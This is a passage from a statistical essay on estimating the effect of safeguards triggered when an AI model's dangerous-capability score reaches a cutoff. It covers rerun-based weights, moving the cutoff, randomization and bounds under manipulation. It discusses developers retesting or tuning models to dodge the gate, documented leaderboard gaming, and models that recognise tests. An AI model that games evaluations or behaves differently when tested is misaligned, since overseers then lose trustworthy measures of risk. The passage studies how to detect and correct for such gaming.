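All four intervals exclude zero, the first only barely. The first is wider because its method does not assume that retention changes smoothly with the count. The noise guarantees only a little smoothness. In the 2024 version, the noise alone implied a curvature limit of 31.3, whereas a polynomial fitted to the data suggested 1.46. When Eckles and colleagues used the limit of 31.3 in the method in the last row, the interval ran from −0.06 to 0.20. Most of the precision of the ordinary estimates therefore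 came from smoothness that the analysts inferred from the data, perhaps correctly, but that the noise does not guarantee.

The noise-based interval has its own weak point because it assumes that repeat measurements from one laboratory describe the noise in the programme's counts. It also sets M to zero, which treats the effect as the same for every patient. If effects differ, the interval still covers an average effect, with weights chosen for precision, and it remains a valid test of whether eligibility had any effect.

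### Why it is safer to underestimate the noise

An analyst rarely knows the noise SD exactly, and underestimating it has very different consequences from overestimating it. Suppose the noise in the gate score has an SD of 5 and the analyst assumes 4. Normal noise with a variance of 25 can be split into two independent normal parts with variances of 9 and 16. Let U′ be the true score plus the part with variance 9. The gate score is then U′ plus noise with an SD of 4, as the analyst assumed. The method works for any distribution of true scores, so it also works for U′, provided the remaining noise is exogenous given U′.

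Having less noise to work with widens the interval, because the analyst treats fewer models as ones that could have landed on either side of the cutoff. The meaning of "true score" also changes slightly, which matters if the analyst wants to estimate the effect at a true score of exactly 70.

Overestimating the noise can't be justified in the same way. An analyst who assumes an SD of 8 attributes real differences in ability to luck, and so treats strong and weak models as comparable. In a simulation with 10,000 cases and a true noise SD of 0.5, Eckles and colleagues found that the 95% intervals had the right coverage when they assumed an SD of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. When they assumed 0.9, the intervals contained the true effect only about 65% of the time.

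For the 84-question test, assuming a noise SD of 3.8 errs on the side of caution if the gate draws new questions for each model. Assuming an SD of 5 when every model faces the same questions is the more dangerous mistake, because it overstates the noise.

### Retesting a stored model

The calculations so far were needed because nobody knew how likely each patient's measured count was to fall below 350. Statisticians call the probability that a case gets the action its *propensity score*, and they can use much simpler methods once they know it. Eckles and colleagues point out that this probability depends on a patient's true count, which nobody observes. Doctors cannot estimate the true count through repeated testing, because they cannot draw blood from each patient a hundred times and the disease would progress between tests.

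A developer can do the equivalent by restoring the exact model version used in the official run, repeating the evaluation 100 times and counting how often the score reaches 70. In the running example, a model with a true score of 66 would reach 70 in 21% of runs, and one with a true score of 72 would do so in 66%. With 100 reruns, the estimate of this share has a standard error of about 4 or 5 percentage points for these models. If the noise is normal with a known SD, the analyst can instead estimate the share from the average score, which reduces the standard error for the model at 66 from about 4 points to 3.

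The analyst weights each model with safeguards by 1/e and each model without them by 1/(1 − e), where e is the model's chance of reaching the cutoff.

| True score | Chance of safeguards | Weight with safeguards | Weight without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.3% | 44 | 1.02 |
| 66 | 21% | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| 70 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 72 | 66% | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 80 | 97.7% | 1.02 | 44 |

Suppose a developer has 100 models with a true score of 66 and 100 with a true score of 72. About 21 of the weaker models and 66 of the stronger ones get safeguards. The models with safeguards average 11.1 incidents per million sessions and those without average 14.1, a difference of −3.1 before rounding. This understates the true average effect on the 200 models, which is −3.7, because the models with safeguards are mostly the stronger ones, which would cause more incidents anyway. Weighting makes the 21 weaker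 models with safeguards represent all 100 weaker models, and the 34 stronger models without safeguards represent all 100 stronger ones. The weighted averages are 10.9 and 14.6, a difference of −3.7.

This calculation doesn't use the distance between a model's official score and 70. A model that scored 62 contributes as long as it had a reasonable chance of scoring 70 or more. The analyst also doesn't need to fit a line, choose a bandwidth or assume a limit on the outcome.

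Models whose chance of getting safeguards is close to 0% or 100% are still of little use. A model with a true score of 50 would reach 70 in about 3 runs out of 100,000, so there is almost no data on how safeguards would affect it. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (Kluger and Owen, 2021) mentions a common rule of thumb of dropping cases whose chance lies outside 10% to 90%. In the running example, this keeps models with true scores from about 64 to 76. They make up 83 of every 1,000 models, of which 28 get safeguards and 55 do not.

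A smoother alternative weights models with safeguards by 1 − e and models without them by e. No weight can then exceed 1, and each true score counts in proportion to e(1 − e), which is largest at 70 and almost zero at 50. The average effect with these weights is −3.0. With 1,000 models, this estimate is as precise as one from a coin-toss experiment with 78 models. If outcomes have an SD of 10 among models with the same true score, detecting the effect with 80% probability requires about 4,600 models. Fitted lines would need 12,000, but even 4,600 would take more than 90 years to collect in an industry that produces 50 models a year.

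### What the weights require

The reruns must repeat the official procedure, with the same tools, prompts, computing limits and graders. If the gate drew new questions for each model, each rerun must draw new questions too. The official score must also be a single draw from the same process. If a developer ran the test several times and kept the most convenient result, the model's chance of crossing the threshold was different from the chance estimated from the reruns.

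Each model's crossing rate is more reliable than a rate based on its average score. In the earlier example of models that sometimes recognise a test, both kinds had a true score of 60, but the steady kind reached 70 in 2% of runs and the erratic kind in 49%. A formula based on the average would assign 2% to both. Counting the crossings gives each kind its correct weight, so the link between test recognition and later incidents no longer biases the estimate. The noise in the official run still has to be exogenous, so it can't come from server faults that outlast the test.

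A handful of reruns is not enough. With ten, about 9% of models with a true score of 66 would never reach 70, so their estimated chance of doing so would be zero. The analyst should also leave the official run out of the count, because including it would raise the estimated chance for exactly the models that got safeguards.

A developer might save money by retesting only the models whose official score fell between 65 and 75. This is legitimate if the analyst calculates each model's chance of reaching 70 among only the runs that land in that range. A model with a true score of 66 reaches 70 in 21% of all runs but in 32% of the runs that land between 65 and 75, so 32% is the right figure here. Eckles and colleagues warn that an analyst cannot instead weight by the chance that a model would reach 70 again, given its official score. That chance is about 28% for models that scored 70.

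Another way to save money is to retest a random sample of models and apply the results to the rest. *Identifying average causal effect in regression discontinuity design with auxiliary data* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) develops a method of this kind for a programme in Chongqing, China. Children with autism received vitamin A if their blood retinol was below normal. The body has to convert retinol to retinoic acid before using it, and the researchers could not measure retinoic acid until the programme had ended. A second dataset then contained measurements of both.

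Feng and colleagues use the second dataset to calculate a weight for each observed retinol level. Among treated children with the same retinoic acid level, these weights average 1/e, so they can be used without knowing any particular child's propensity score, e. The estimated effect of vitamin A on the severity of autism was favourable but not statistically significant. The method requires the two datasets to have the same joint distribution of retinol and retinoic acid, which is a strong assumption for two groups of children. A developer would meet this requirement by picking the retested models at random.

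The approach is also meant to estimate the average effect on everybody, which requires a real chance of either action at every level of the underlying variable. At a gate with a cutoff of 70, it can't estimate an average over all models, because most have almost no chance of getting safeguards.

### Moving the cutoff or reducing the noise

A developer usually wants to know whether to change the gate. They can use the same framework to decide, because changing the gate changes each model's chance of getting safeguards. If that chance goes from e to e′ for a model with true score u, the expected change in incidents is (e′ − e)τ(u).

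To estimate this without knowing τ, the analyst assigns (e′ − e)Y/e to each model with safeguards and −(e′ − e)Y/(1 − e) to each model without them. The average of these values over all models estimates the change in incidents per model. The analyst gets both e and e′ from the reruns. For a cutoff of 65 instead of 70, e′ is the share of a model's stored scores that reach 65. For a less noisy test, the analyst averages the runs in groups of four, which halves the noise if each run used new questions, and e′ is the share of these averages that reach 70.

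The table applies both changes to equal numbers of models at true scores of 66, 70 and 74.

| True score | Effect of safeguards | Chance now | Chance with cutoff 65 | Change in incidents | Chance with half the noise | Change in incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | −2.8 | 21% | 58% | −1.03 | 5% | +0.44 |
| 70 | −4.0 | 50% | 84% | −1.37 | 50% | 0 |
| 74 | −5.2 | 79% | 96% | −0.92 | 95% | −0.82 |
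| Average | −4.0 | 50% | 79% | −1.10 | 50% | −0.13 |

Lowering the cutoff prevents more incidents because it gives safeguards to more models. Halving the noise leaves the share of models with safeguards at 50% but shifts the safeguards from weaker models to stronger ones, which benefit more. This improvement, 0.13 incidents per model, is small because safeguards also help the models that lose them.

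Changing the test therefore removes safeguards from some models, and an analysis should count them. The 2024 version of the method gives a formula for the average effect on cases that only the new test would treat. Here that average is −4.4, a large benefit, but an equal number of models would lose their safeguards, and the average effect of safeguards on those models is −3.6. Each group makes up about 16% of the models, so the net change is 16% of the difference between the two averages, or −0.13.

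In the full population of the running example, halving the noise would slightly increase incidents, by 0.02 per model. Most models have true scores far below 70, so noise lifts many more models over the cutoff than it drops below it. With half the noise, only 26 of every 1,000 models would get safeguards instead of 37. Whether that is an improvement depends on the drawbacks of safeguards. If those are as bad as 3 incidents per million sessions, as in an earlier example, the net benefit of the gate rises from 0.032 to 0.046 incidents per model. A developer that looked only at incidents would conclude that the more accurate test was harmful, but incidents were lower with the noisier test because its errors put safeguards on more models.

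Without reruns, the analyst can estimate the effect of a new cutoff from gate scores and a known noise distribution. If the cutoff moves from 70 to 65, the target weight for each true score is its chance of producing a gate score of at least 65 but below 70. Eckles and colleagues tried this on the mathematics scores of 18,174 American children. They invented a treatment whose effect they could calculate for each child and which varied strongly with the score. Their intervals contained the true effect at other scores and for other cutoffs, and were narrowest near the actual cutoff.

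For a noise-reduction policy, underestimating the present noise is no longer harmless, because the size of the change depends on that noise. Both calculations also assume that developers do not respond to the new rule by changing their models.

If the cutoff changes, later data can test the prediction. Zambia raised its CD4 limit for HIV treatment from 350 to 500 in 2014, and *Estimating the real-world effects of expanding antiretroviral treatment eligibility* (Mody et al., 2018) compared patients who enrolled just before and just after the guideline changed. The review *Interventions to improve early retention of patients in antiretroviral therapy programmes* reports that retention at six months rose by 4.1 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.7). That figure averages over everyone who enrolled, including patients who were already eligible. The guideline also extended treatment to all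 pregnant and breastfeeding women. An analyst would therefore have to scale down an estimate for newly eligible patients, and adjust it for the other change, before comparing it with the 4.1 points.

### Deliberate randomization near the cutoff

A developer that controls the gate can randomize deliberately instead of relying on accidental noise. In a *tie-breaker design*, cases with high scores get the action, cases with low scores do not, and a coin toss decides for those in between. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2020) was motivated by customer loyalty schemes and scholarships, where giving the benefit entirely at random would waste much of it.

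With a coin toss, the analyst knows the exact chance of the action, without having to know the noise distribution or assume that the noise is exogenous. The analyst can also estimate the effect at any score within the randomized range. Even for the effect at a single score, Kluger and Owen calculate that a plain cutoff needs about 2.8 times as many cases as the coin toss in large samples.

Owen and Varian also work out how much randomization is worth having. Suppose scores are evenly spread, half the cases get the action, and outcomes follow a straight line in each group. If a coin toss decides for a share Δ of the cases, in the middle of the range, the estimate is

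1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

times as efficient as with a plain cutoff. Randomizing 20% of cases improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.2, randomizing half gives 2.3, and randomizing everyone gives 4. Meanwhile, the benefit of directing the action to high scorers falls by the fraction Δ², which is 4% at Δ = 0.2 and 25% at Δ = 0.5. A narrow range is therefore cheap, but it does not improve the estimate much if the analyst fits lines to all the cases. If the fitted lines include cases outside the range, the estimate also depends on the lines being right there.

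Kluger and Owen cite Boruch's 1975 argument that the differences between cases near a cutoff are essentially arbitrary, because the score is an imperfect measure. This is partly true of two models that score 68 and 72. In the running example, there is a 31% chance that the model with the lower score has the higher true score. But the model that scored 72 is still stronger in most such pairs, and the developer chose the cutoff because it considered stronger models dangerous.

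Randomizing on both sides of 70 would remove safeguards from some models that the rule covers. For models that score between 70 and 72, removing them would add an average of 3 incidents per million sessions. That may be acceptable if an incident is a wrong answer that somebody can correct, but not if it could be help with a biological weapon, because the users and bystanders who bear the risk have not agreed to it and nobody can reverse the harm. A developer also cannot randomize safeguards that it has a legal duty to apply.

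A safer version randomizes only below the cutoff, so no model loses safeguards that the existing rule provides. Every model that scores 70 or more keeps its safeguards, and a coin toss decides whether each model that scores from 65 up to 70 gets them too. Comparing the two groups below the cutoff shows how safeguards affect the models that would gain them if the developer lowered the cutoff to 65. The developer should toss the coin after the score is final and record the result, so that nobody can repeat the toss or adjust the score in response.

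This design still needs about 690 models between 65 and 70 to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect of −2.1, which means evaluating 13,000 models in all. Gates on software versions or single requests are better candidates. The consulting firm's gate described earlier sends a version to manual review when its regression risk reaches 0.5. The firm could also send a random half of the versions with a risk between 0.4 and 0.5, though this would take some of its reviewers' time. A developer that uses a classifier to select requests for closer inspection could do the same just below its cutoff. One day of traffic might supply more cases than the industry's frontier models would in a century.

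## Retesting and other responses to the gate

In the estimates so far, we have assumed that each official score is a single draw and that developers build the same models with or without a gate. But a developer that wants to avoid the safeguards can repeat the test and pick a score, change a model after a bad result, or train its models with the test in mind. These responses affect the comparison at the cutoff in different ways.

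### Choosing among repeated tests

A model with a true score of 74 scores below 70 in 21% of runs. If the developer runs the test five times with new questions each time, and the lowest score counts, the model avoids the safeguards in 1 − 0.788⁵ = 70% of cases. If all five runs use the same 84 questions, the error from the choice of questions is the same in every run, and the chance drops to 53%.

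Whether retesting spoils the comparison depends on when the developer chose the rule for which score counts. Suppose its policy has always been to count the lowest of five scores. The running variable is then that lowest score, which nobody controls exactly, so by Lee's argument the jump is still a valid effect. However, the models at the cutoff are different from those a single test would put there.

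| Score that counts | Chance of safeguards at a true score of 66 | Chance at 74 | Average true score at the cutoff | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 21% | 79% | 66.0 | −2.8 |
| Average of five | 4% | 96% | 69.0 | −3.7 |
| Highest of five | 70% | over 99.9% | 62.7 | −1.8 |
| Lowest of five | under 0.1% | 30% | 73.4 | −5.0 |

Counting the highest score is a cautious rule for dangerous capabilities, because it gives safeguards to any model that reaches the cutoff even once. It has the smallest jump in the table because it raises many weak models' recorded scores to the cutoff. A large jump is not evidence that a gate is strict, since counting the lowest score has the largest jump but lets most models with a true score of 74 through without safeguards.

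Suppose instead that the developer has no such policy and repeats the test only when it dislikes the result. It stops at the first score below 70 and reports that one. If five runs all reach 70, it stops and reports the fifth. The model with a true score of 74 still avoids the safeguards 70% of the time, but the comparison is no longer valid.

To see why, let q be the chance that a single run of some model reaches 70. The model can report a score just below 70 on any of its five runs, provided that all earlier runs reached 70. It can report a score just above 70 only on its fifth run. Compared with a single official run, such reports become more or less frequent by these factors:

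just below 70: 1 + q + q² + q³ + q⁴

just above 70: q⁴

For a model with a true score of 66 the factors are 1.3 and 0.002, and for one with a true score of 74 they are 3.3 and 0.39. Weak models almost disappear from the upper side. The average true score is 67.7 just below the cutoff and 73.4 just above it. If incidents without safeguards are 15 + 0.4(u − 70), as before, the models just above would cause 2.3 more incidents than those just below even if nobody had safeguards. The safeguards prevent 5.0 incidents in the models just above, but the analyst sees a drop of only 2.7. (This is close to the jump for a single run, but only by coincidence.)

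With a complete log of the runs, the analyst could in principle solve the problem by using each model's first score as the running variable in a fuzzy design. No model that first scores just below 70 gets safeguards, while about 5% of those that first score just above 70 still get them after four more attempts. Dividing the jump in incidents by that share gives the correct effect of −5.0 for those models. But the jump is only about 0.26, so detecting it would take more than 100 times as many models as at a gate without retests.

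### Changing the model between tests

A developer may also retrain a model after a bad score and test it again, so the later score is partly a result of the gate. The highest of a model's scores correctly shows whether it ever reached the cutoff, but it may be one of these later scores. Hait's *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* works out how using the highest score affects the estimate, with the hospital alerts described earlier as its example.

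In Hait's simplest example, each patient has two assessments, with independent scores spread evenly between −1 and 1. A score of 0 or more triggers an alert, and an alert at either assessment leads to treatment. Let Z be the second score a patient would have without an earlier alert. The risk of a bad outcome is 40% + 20% × Z without treatment, and treatment lowers it by 4 percentage points. An alert at the first assessment also lowers the second score by 1 in half the patients and raises it by 1 in the other half.

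Among patients whose highest score is just below 0, half had a first score just below 0 and a lower second score, so their Z averages −0.5. The other half had a second score just below 0, so their Z is about 0. The overall average is −0.25, which gives a risk of 35%.

Among patients whose highest score is just above 0, half reached it at the second assessment, and their Z is about 0. The others reached it at the first assessment and scored lower at the second. If the alert raised a patient's second score by 1, that score became the highest, so the patient is not in this group. If the alert lowered it by 1, the patient stays in the group whatever Z was, so Z averages 0 among these patients instead of −0.5. The average across the whole group is therefore 0. The risk would be 40% without treatment and is 36% with it.

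The comparison gives a 1-point rise in risk (36% − 35%), although treatment lowers every patient's risk by 4 points. The number of patients does not jump at the cutoff, because the alert moves as many patients out of the group just above the cutoff as into it.

More data make this error worse because the interval narrows around the wrong number. In Hait's simulations of this example, 95% intervals contained the true effect in 81.5% of samples of 20,000 patients but in only 32.5% of samples of 200,000. The analysis of the larger samples also used a narrower bandwidth.

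If alerts can move later scores in only one direction, a jump in the density of patients at the cutoff can indeed reveal bias. Hait proves that the bias then equals this jump, as a share of the density just above the cutoff, multiplied by a difference in untreated risk. The difference is between the patients whom the alert adds to or removes from the group just above the cutoff and the patients just below it. If every alert lowers the second score by 0.5, the jump is 20% and the difference is 10 points, so the bias is 2 points and a true effect of −4 appears as −2.

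Hait constructed the two-way case and did not show that it happens in any hospital, but it is at least plausible at an AI gate. After an alarming first score, a model's later scores might fall because of safety training, or rise because evaluators look harder and find abilities they had missed.

Hait's remedy is to use the first score, which no alert has affected. All patients with a first score just above 0 get treatment, and so do half of those just below, after their second assessment. The jump in risk is −2 points, and dividing it by the 0.5 jump in the chance of treatment gives −4. In the simulations this estimate averaged −3.9, and its intervals contained the true effect about 96% of the time.

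The remedy assumes that early and late treatment have the same effect, and that the first alert affects the outcome only through treatment. Retraining can violate the second assumption. Suppose a model scores 72, the developer retrains it, and it then scores 66, so the developer deploys it without safeguards. Crossing the cutoff has changed the model, so the ratio of jumps no longer isolates the effect of safeguards. The jump at the first score still measures the total effect of reaching 70 on the first test, including any retraining that follows.

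### Tuning to the test

Tuning changes a model's score without changing the ability the test is supposed to measure, so it adds to the systematic error discussed earlier. Tuning before a single official run leaves the comparison valid, but it changes which models score at the cutoff.

Suppose every developer tunes its models to score 4 points lower, while the models' real abilities, and so the effects of safeguards, stay the same. Models that score 70 then have an average real ability of 69.2 instead of 66, and the jump grows from −2.8 to −3.8. An analyst who looked only at the jump would conclude that the gate had improved, even though the number of models with safeguards had dropped from 37 to 16 in every 1,000.

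The documented cases of selection and tuning show what developers do when they want a high score, but they all come from public benchmarks and none involves a safety gate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Some developers could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and another 16 on the image leaderboard.

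Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model to see how much scores could differ by luck. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap is within the margin of error of about 20 points on each score, and a developer that publishes the better of two scores gains from this error. Two different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097.

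Singh and colleagues also tested how much a model gains from training on Arena data. When they raised the share of this data in the training mix from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on a test closely related to the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the experiments don't depend on anyone's motives.

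Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, gave further evidence about Llama 4 in January 2026. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him telling the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". If a developer did this at a gate, the model with the official score would not be the model it releases.

Picking the best visible score can also lead to a worse result. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports its author's results in a machine-learning contest on Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one set of questions and a hidden set decides the result. The author's best entry on the hidden set scored 0.860 there and 0.844 on the visible set. The entry with the best visible score, 0.856, was among the worst on the hidden set.

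Selection inflates a score less when the candidates are more alike. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that picking the best of 27 related versions requires the same correction as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how correlated the versions' scores are. Their correction applies to selection from a fixed set of candidates, not to tuning, where a developer uses each result to design the next candidate.

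Selection is not always the main problem. Yang and Chen examined 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard in which one developer's model ranked directly above another's. In 391 of them, the gap was not statistically significant even before any correction for hidden versions.

Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers how many candidates they tested and whether they fixed that set before seeing any results. Fresh data can then confirm the winner's score. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail, including checks for leaked questions and a second score on cleaner ones. The equivalent for a gate is a log of every run of every version and an official run on questions the developer has never seen.

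### Counting cases on each side

If developers can choose their side of the cutoff, scores should pile up on the side they prefer. McCrary proposed the *density test* in 2008 to check for this. The analyst counts the cases in narrow bins of the score, fits a smooth curve to the counts on each side, and tests whether the two curves meet at the cutoff. Comparing raw counts would be misleading because high scores are rarer even when developers can't choose their side.

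If every developer retested up to five times until it got a score below 70, reported scores would be about 30 times as common just below the cutoff as just above it, which would be obvious. If only one developer in ten did this, scores just above would be 14% less common than scores just below. An analyst would need about 1,400 models very close to the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, even without allowing for the natural slope of the score distribution. Frontier developers produce far too few models for this, as they do for estimating the jump.

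Gerard, Rokkanen and Rothe (2020), in *Bounds on treatment effects in regression discontinuity designs*, criticise how researchers usually use the test. Researchers tend to proceed as if nobody had manipulated the scores when they find no significant jump, although the sample may be too small to detect it. If they do find one, they often abandon the cutoff, even though the manipulation may be too rare to matter much.

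The density test is inconclusive even with a large sample. In Hait's example, the density is continuous but the estimate has the wrong sign. The density can also jump for a harmless reason, such as one laboratory rounding its scores.

### Bounds when some scores are manipulated

Gerard and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a range of possible effects. They divide cases into two groups. Manipulated cases always end up on the preferred side of the cutoff, while the rest behave as in an ordinary regression discontinuity design. Without manipulation the density would be continuous, so any surplus on the preferred side reveals the share of manipulated cases there. When developers want to stay below the cutoff, that share is

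m = 1 − (density just above) / (density just below).

The analyst cannot identify these cases, but can consider the two extremes, in which they have the highest or the lowest outcomes on their side of the cutoff.

Suppose that after smoothing there are 100 models just below the cutoff and 80 just above it, so m = 20%. The models just above the cutoff average 10 incidents per million sessions. Those just below fall into five equal groups with 4, 9, 13, 18 and 26 incidents, an average of 14, so the ordinary estimate is −4. If the manipulated models are the 20 with the most incidents, the other 80 average 11 and the effect is −1. If they are the 20 with the fewest, the others average 16.5 and the effect is −6.5. The safeguards reduce incidents by between 1 and 6.5 per million sessions for the models that nobody manipulated. A confidence interval would be wider than this range because the analyst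 has to estimate m and the averages.

Gerard and colleagues recommend the method whatever the density test shows. It assumes that manipulation goes in only one direction and always succeeds. For retesting, this is only approximately true, because a developer that stops after five attempts sometimes fails.

Gerard and colleagues applied the method to unemployment insurance in Brazil, where laid-off workers qualified only if at least 16 months had passed since the layoff for which they last drew benefits. An estimated 6.4% of workers just past the 16-month mark were there because of manipulation, such as persuading an employer to delay the layoff. The ordinary estimate showed eligibility adding 61.9 days without a formal job over the next two years. The method's bounds were 31.4 and 80.9 days.

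Even a small share of manipulated cases can therefore leave much uncertainty, especially if a few cases have extreme outcomes. When Gerard and colleagues counted only the first six months after the layoff, the estimate was 29.4 days, with bounds of 26.4 and 38.7. The effect on the median was also less uncertain, with bounds of 75 and 98 days. Incident counts may well have a long tail, in which case an analyst could cap them or study the median model.

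An analyst who thinks manipulation is rare can instead report a *breakdown point*, the largest share of manipulated cases at which the confidence interval still excludes zero. Readers can then judge whether that much manipulation is plausible.

Some researchers use doughnut designs to address suspected manipulation as well as measurement error. Gerard and colleagues object that this extends trends from further away from the cutoff to a hypothetical population that might never appear there.

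For scores that come in steps, as on a test with few questions, *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019) estimates what the distribution would look like without manipulation and then derives bounds from it. This requires an assumption about the distribution's shape that rules out, among other things, two separate peaks.

### What the gate changes on both sides

Even a valid estimate of the jump at the cutoff misses part of the gate's effect. The developers of models just above and just below the cutoff all knew about the gate. If the gate makes them all more careful and incidents drop by the same amount on both sides, the jump stays the same.

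The omitted effect of the gate on developers' safety work can be larger than the effect of the safeguards. In the running example, safeguards prevent an average of 3.9 incidents per million sessions in 37 of every 1,000 models, which averages 0.14 across all models. If the gate also led developers to do safety work that prevented 1 incident per million sessions in every model, that benefit would be about seven times as large. If it instead led them to neglect risks that the test doesn't cover, an extra 0.15 incidents per million sessions in every model would cancel the benefit of the safeguards.

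*Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (Imai, Nishida and Okamoto, 2026) separates the two effects using an experiment by Berry, Kim and Son in Malawi. In February 2015, the experimenters randomly assigned some students to a scholarship scheme and others to a control group with no scholarships. Students in the scheme received about $10 if they scored in the top 15% on an exam in June. The outcome was the score on a test the following March.

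The jump at the cutoff within the scheme measures the effect of receiving the money. Imai and colleagues estimated the *incentive response*, the effect of being in the scheme at all, by comparing students who had just missed the award with control students of the same rank on the June exam. Neither group received money, but only the first had competed for it. The table gives the estimates for sixth-graders at the cutoff, in units of the March test score, with 95% intervals.

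| Effect | Bandwidths chosen for the whole curves | Bandwidth chosen for the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the award | 0.42 (−1.01 to 1.73) | 0.42 (0.60 to 3.02) |
| Incentive response | −1.07 (−1.63 to −0.05) | −1.11 (−2.67 to −1.32) |
| Total | −0.66 (−1.67 to 0.71) | −0.69 (−1.26 to 0.89) |

The money seems to have helped, but being in the scheme did more than twice as much harm. Imai and colleagues suggest that the demanding target discouraged students. Berry, Kim and Son had found that motivation to study fell in the scheme, except among students who were already doing well.

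The evidence for a negative incentive response is stronger than the evidence that the scheme did harm overall, because both intervals for the total include zero. Two intervals in the last column do not contain their own estimates. This can happen because the intervals correct for curvature and the estimates do not, but it shows how much the results depend on that correction.

The comparison also assumes that the scheme did not change how the students ranked on the June exam. Under a weaker assumption, which lets individual ranks change as long as they stay the same on average, the incentive response lies between −1.50 and −1.07, before allowing for sampling error.

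At an AI gate, noise would change models' ranks from one run to the next, but that alone need not invalidate the comparison. If the gate shifted all true scores equally and left the noise unchanged, models at the same rank with and without a gate would still have the same mix of abilities. But if only some developers tuned their models, those models would drop in rank, and the comparison would mix tuned models with weaker ones.

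To separate the two effects for AI gates, researchers would need data from developers or teams that faced different rules. Ideally, a company with many product teams would randomly assign some to a gate at 70 and others to no gate, and tell them before they start work. Every team would take the same test, but the score would have consequences only for those with a gate. If random assignment is impossible, researchers could compare years with different cutoffs, but only if the models are otherwise similar from year to year, which is unlikely when models improve quickly.

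The company would need the official scores, actions taken and later incidents for teams with and without a gate, and a log of all test runs. A secret second test would show how much of any change in scores came from tuning. If teams with a gate scored lower than the other teams on the official test but the same on the secret one, they had probably tuned their models to the official test.

A third group of teams could face a gate that the company announces only after their models are finished. These teams could not have responded to the gate, so comparing their incidents with those of teams that knew about it would measure the incentive response without any assumption about ranks. If incident rates have an SD of 10, detecting a difference of 1 incident takes about 1,600 cases per group, and more if products from the same team resemble each other.
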